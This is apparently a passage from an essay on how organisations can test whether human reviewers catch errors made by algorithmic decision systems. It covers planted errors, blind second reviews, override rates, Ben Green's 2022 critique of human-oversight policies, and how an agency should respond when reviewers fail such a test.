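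The result probably makes review look slightly better than it is, because reviewers who know they may be tested tend to read more carefully. The wrong scores in Allegheny County avoided that problem because they were accidental, but introducing such errors deliberately could harm real families.

### Blind second reviews

Planted errors only show how reviewers handle mistakes that the organisation already knows about. To find others, the organisation can have a second person re-decide a random sample of cases from the source records, without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample has to include cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the system, because over-reliance would occur in those cases.

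Suppose two reviewers each decide the same 300 yes-or-no cases, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 54 cases. Someone then has to settle those cases with further evidence, such as a call to the employer, and will find the first reviewer wrong in about 27 of them. Both reviewers will be wrong in about three more cases, but nobody will notice those mistakes because the reviewers agree.

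More errors will stay hidden if both reviewers lack the same record. Without the warehouse's hiring form, for example, a second reviewer might have drawn the same wrong conclusion from Sarah Khan's file as the first. The organisation should therefore investigate a few of the cases on which reviewers agreed from scratch and speak to the people concerned.

The first reviewer's errors can also indicate whether the score influenced her. If the system is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, about 27 of her 30 mistakes will be in cases that the system got right. If most of her mistakes repeat the system's, she is probably relying on it too heavily, or both are missing the same fact.

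### Decisions made without the score

An organisation also needs to know whether the score is worth showing. It can hide the score in a random share of cases and compare the decisions, as researchers did in the trial of the Public Safety Assessment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 8%, the organisation would need about 3,200 cases in each group and would have to establish the right answer in every one. A small agency could hardly manage this alone, but agencies that use the same system could combine their cases.

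An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of human oversight in every high-risk use. Its author reported an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An agency therefore can't assume that its reviewers will discover a system's faults through continued use.

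### Following up outcomes

For some decisions, later events show who was right. An insurer that stops paying for nursing-home care can check whether those patients return to hospital within a month more often than similar patients whose care it continued. This takes time and often reveals only one kind of mistake. A lender learns which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. If cases reach reviewers at random, the organisation can partly solve this problem by comparing the results of strict and lenient reviewers.

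Better records would make follow-up easier. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes recording each exchange between an expert and an AI system in eight standard fields, including the recommendation, the reasons for it and whether the expert overrode it. Another AI model would score how well the recommendation fits the organisation's policy and how well evidence supports it. In one hypothetical case, a system recommends refusing a mortgage because of the applicant's short employment history. The recommendation fits the lender's policy, but research shows that a short employment history is a weak predictor of default once the lender accounts for income stability.

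The two scores differed for 51% of the outputs in a small trial, so keeping them separate seems sensible. But Tempest-Walters leaves the main question, whether the scores predict real outcomes, to future studies. He also accepts that using one opaque model to judge another is somewhat circular.

### Why the override rate proves little

Managers often look at how frequently reviewers override the system, because the software counts this automatically. They can learn very little from this rate alone. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers override 50 outputs, a rate of 5%. If each case has only two possible answers, the number of errors after review could range from 0 to 100, depending on which outputs the reviewers overrode.

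| Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 0 | 50 | 90% |

Someone who overrode 50 cases at random would expect to correct two or three errors, and accuracy would fall to about 90.5%. Review makes decisions more accurate than the system's alone only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

A very low override rate is more informative if the organisation knows how often the system is wrong. If reviewers had overridden only 10 outputs in this example, they would have left at least 40 errors uncorrected.

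### Green's survey and proposal

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments have accepted human review without evidence that it works. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world, mostly laws and proposed laws, but also official guidance and material on two controversial American uses of risk scores. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

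Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. In London, for instance, police officers judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Green also cites studies in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

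He also argues that promising human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system and harder to hold anyone senior responsible for it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

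Green argues that if officials would trust a system only if people often overrode it, they should improve the system or stop using it. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they became. For other uses, agencies would have to consider how far the decision depends on individual judgement and how well the algorithm has performed in open, rigorous tests. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, but software could make most of the decision when it follows fixed rules and the algorithm is reliable.

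In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would test this in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. Before adopting the algorithm, it would have to publish its case and win approval from the public or an elected body, and it would keep monitoring the results afterward. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council approves it.

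Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. It keeps the files, chooses the software and can pay for a trial, and a person who loses a benefit can do none of these things. His proposal would also have made officials ask obvious questions about Robodebt before they sent any letters.

But Green's evidence that people can't oversee algorithms is more mixed than he suggests, particularly since 2022. In one court, judges working without the Public Safety Assessment outperformed it, and Green acknowledges that hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores. Many of the experiments he relies on gave people little or no information that the model lacked. A form of review could therefore fail a laboratory test with members of the public but work well when a trained official has the full file. Agencies should use those early tests to find problems, and judge whether the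 review works by the test with real reviewers.

Green's proposal also requires more evidence for using an algorithm than for continuing to make decisions by hand, which requires none. If an agency's staff wrongly refuse 15% of claims and a reviewed system would wrongly refuse 8%, each month of delay in adopting the system also hurts claimants. A trial should therefore measure officials' errors both with and without the system.

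### The value of individual review

One reply to Green is that people have a claim to individual consideration, even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. Green cites Binns (2020), who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, and Huq (2020), who raises doubts about a general right to a human decision.

Suppose a claimant misses an appointment because her son is in hospital. The software correctly records the absence, and under the usual rule she loses two weeks' benefit. Many people would want an official reviewing the case to waive the penalty. But the waiver wouldn't correct an error in the output, so a test that counted only errors would not count it as a success and might even count it as a mistake.

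Green could accept all of this and answer that the agency shouldn't use an algorithm for such a decision. He and his critics would then agree that a person should decide, and disagree only about whether that person should see a score. Experiments could partly answer that question, since seeing a risk score can lead people to give more weight to risk. An agency could test its own staff with pairs of files that are identical except that one contains a good excuse, and check whether the excuse changes as many decisions when reviewers see a score as when they don't.

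Evidence can show whether reviewers catch errors, respond to people's circumstances and leave claimants feeling fairly treated, but not how many extra errors a society should accept so that everyone gets a hearing, which is a choice for elected politicians. The reply also doesn't justify review that nobody carries out. A patient whose doctor spent 1.2 seconds on the claim received neither an accurate check nor individual consideration.

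### When a test fails

An organisation should decide what counts as failure before it runs a test, because managers can find a reason to accept almost any figure afterwards. Suppose the welfare agency had required its reviewers to catch 80% of planted errors. They caught 30 of 50, or 60%, and the top of the 95% interval is only 72%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

Retraining is the right response if the reviewers had the evidence and didn't recognise the mistake. The agency should show them what they overlooked in each file, then test them again with different files. Retraining won't help much if the logs show that reviewers had two minutes per case or that the decisive record wasn't in the file. The agency then has to redesign the work, for example by adding staff, supplying the record or hiding the score until reviewers have written a provisional view.

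While it does this, it should stop acting on the flags if a mistake could cost someone their income, care or freedom. The Parliament Magazine article similarly recommends not using a system in its current form if human oversight can't prevent its biases. Suspending a system that detects threats is less straightforward, because doing so could leave someone in danger. A platform might keep the flags but have two people judge each one independently until the reviewers pass.

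The agency also has to reopen past cases, since the reviewers were probably missing errors before the test. If they caught 60% of wrong flags, they would have upheld about 3,996 wrong flags a month. If they also upheld 810 correct ones, they made 4,806 decisions against people each month, or 28,836 over six months. At 20 minutes each, rechecking these decisions would take 9,612 hours, or a little over two and a half months for the full team of 33. The team would have time for this if the agency had suspended the system, because no new flags would be arriving.

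The agency should start with people who are still without money, then move to those who are repaying a debt, and pause its debt collection in the meantime. It shouldn't wait for anyone to appeal. To find out how far back to go, it could have fresh reviewers check a random 300 decisions from each earlier month until the error rate falls to a level it agreed in advance to accept. Each month's sample would take 100 hours to check.
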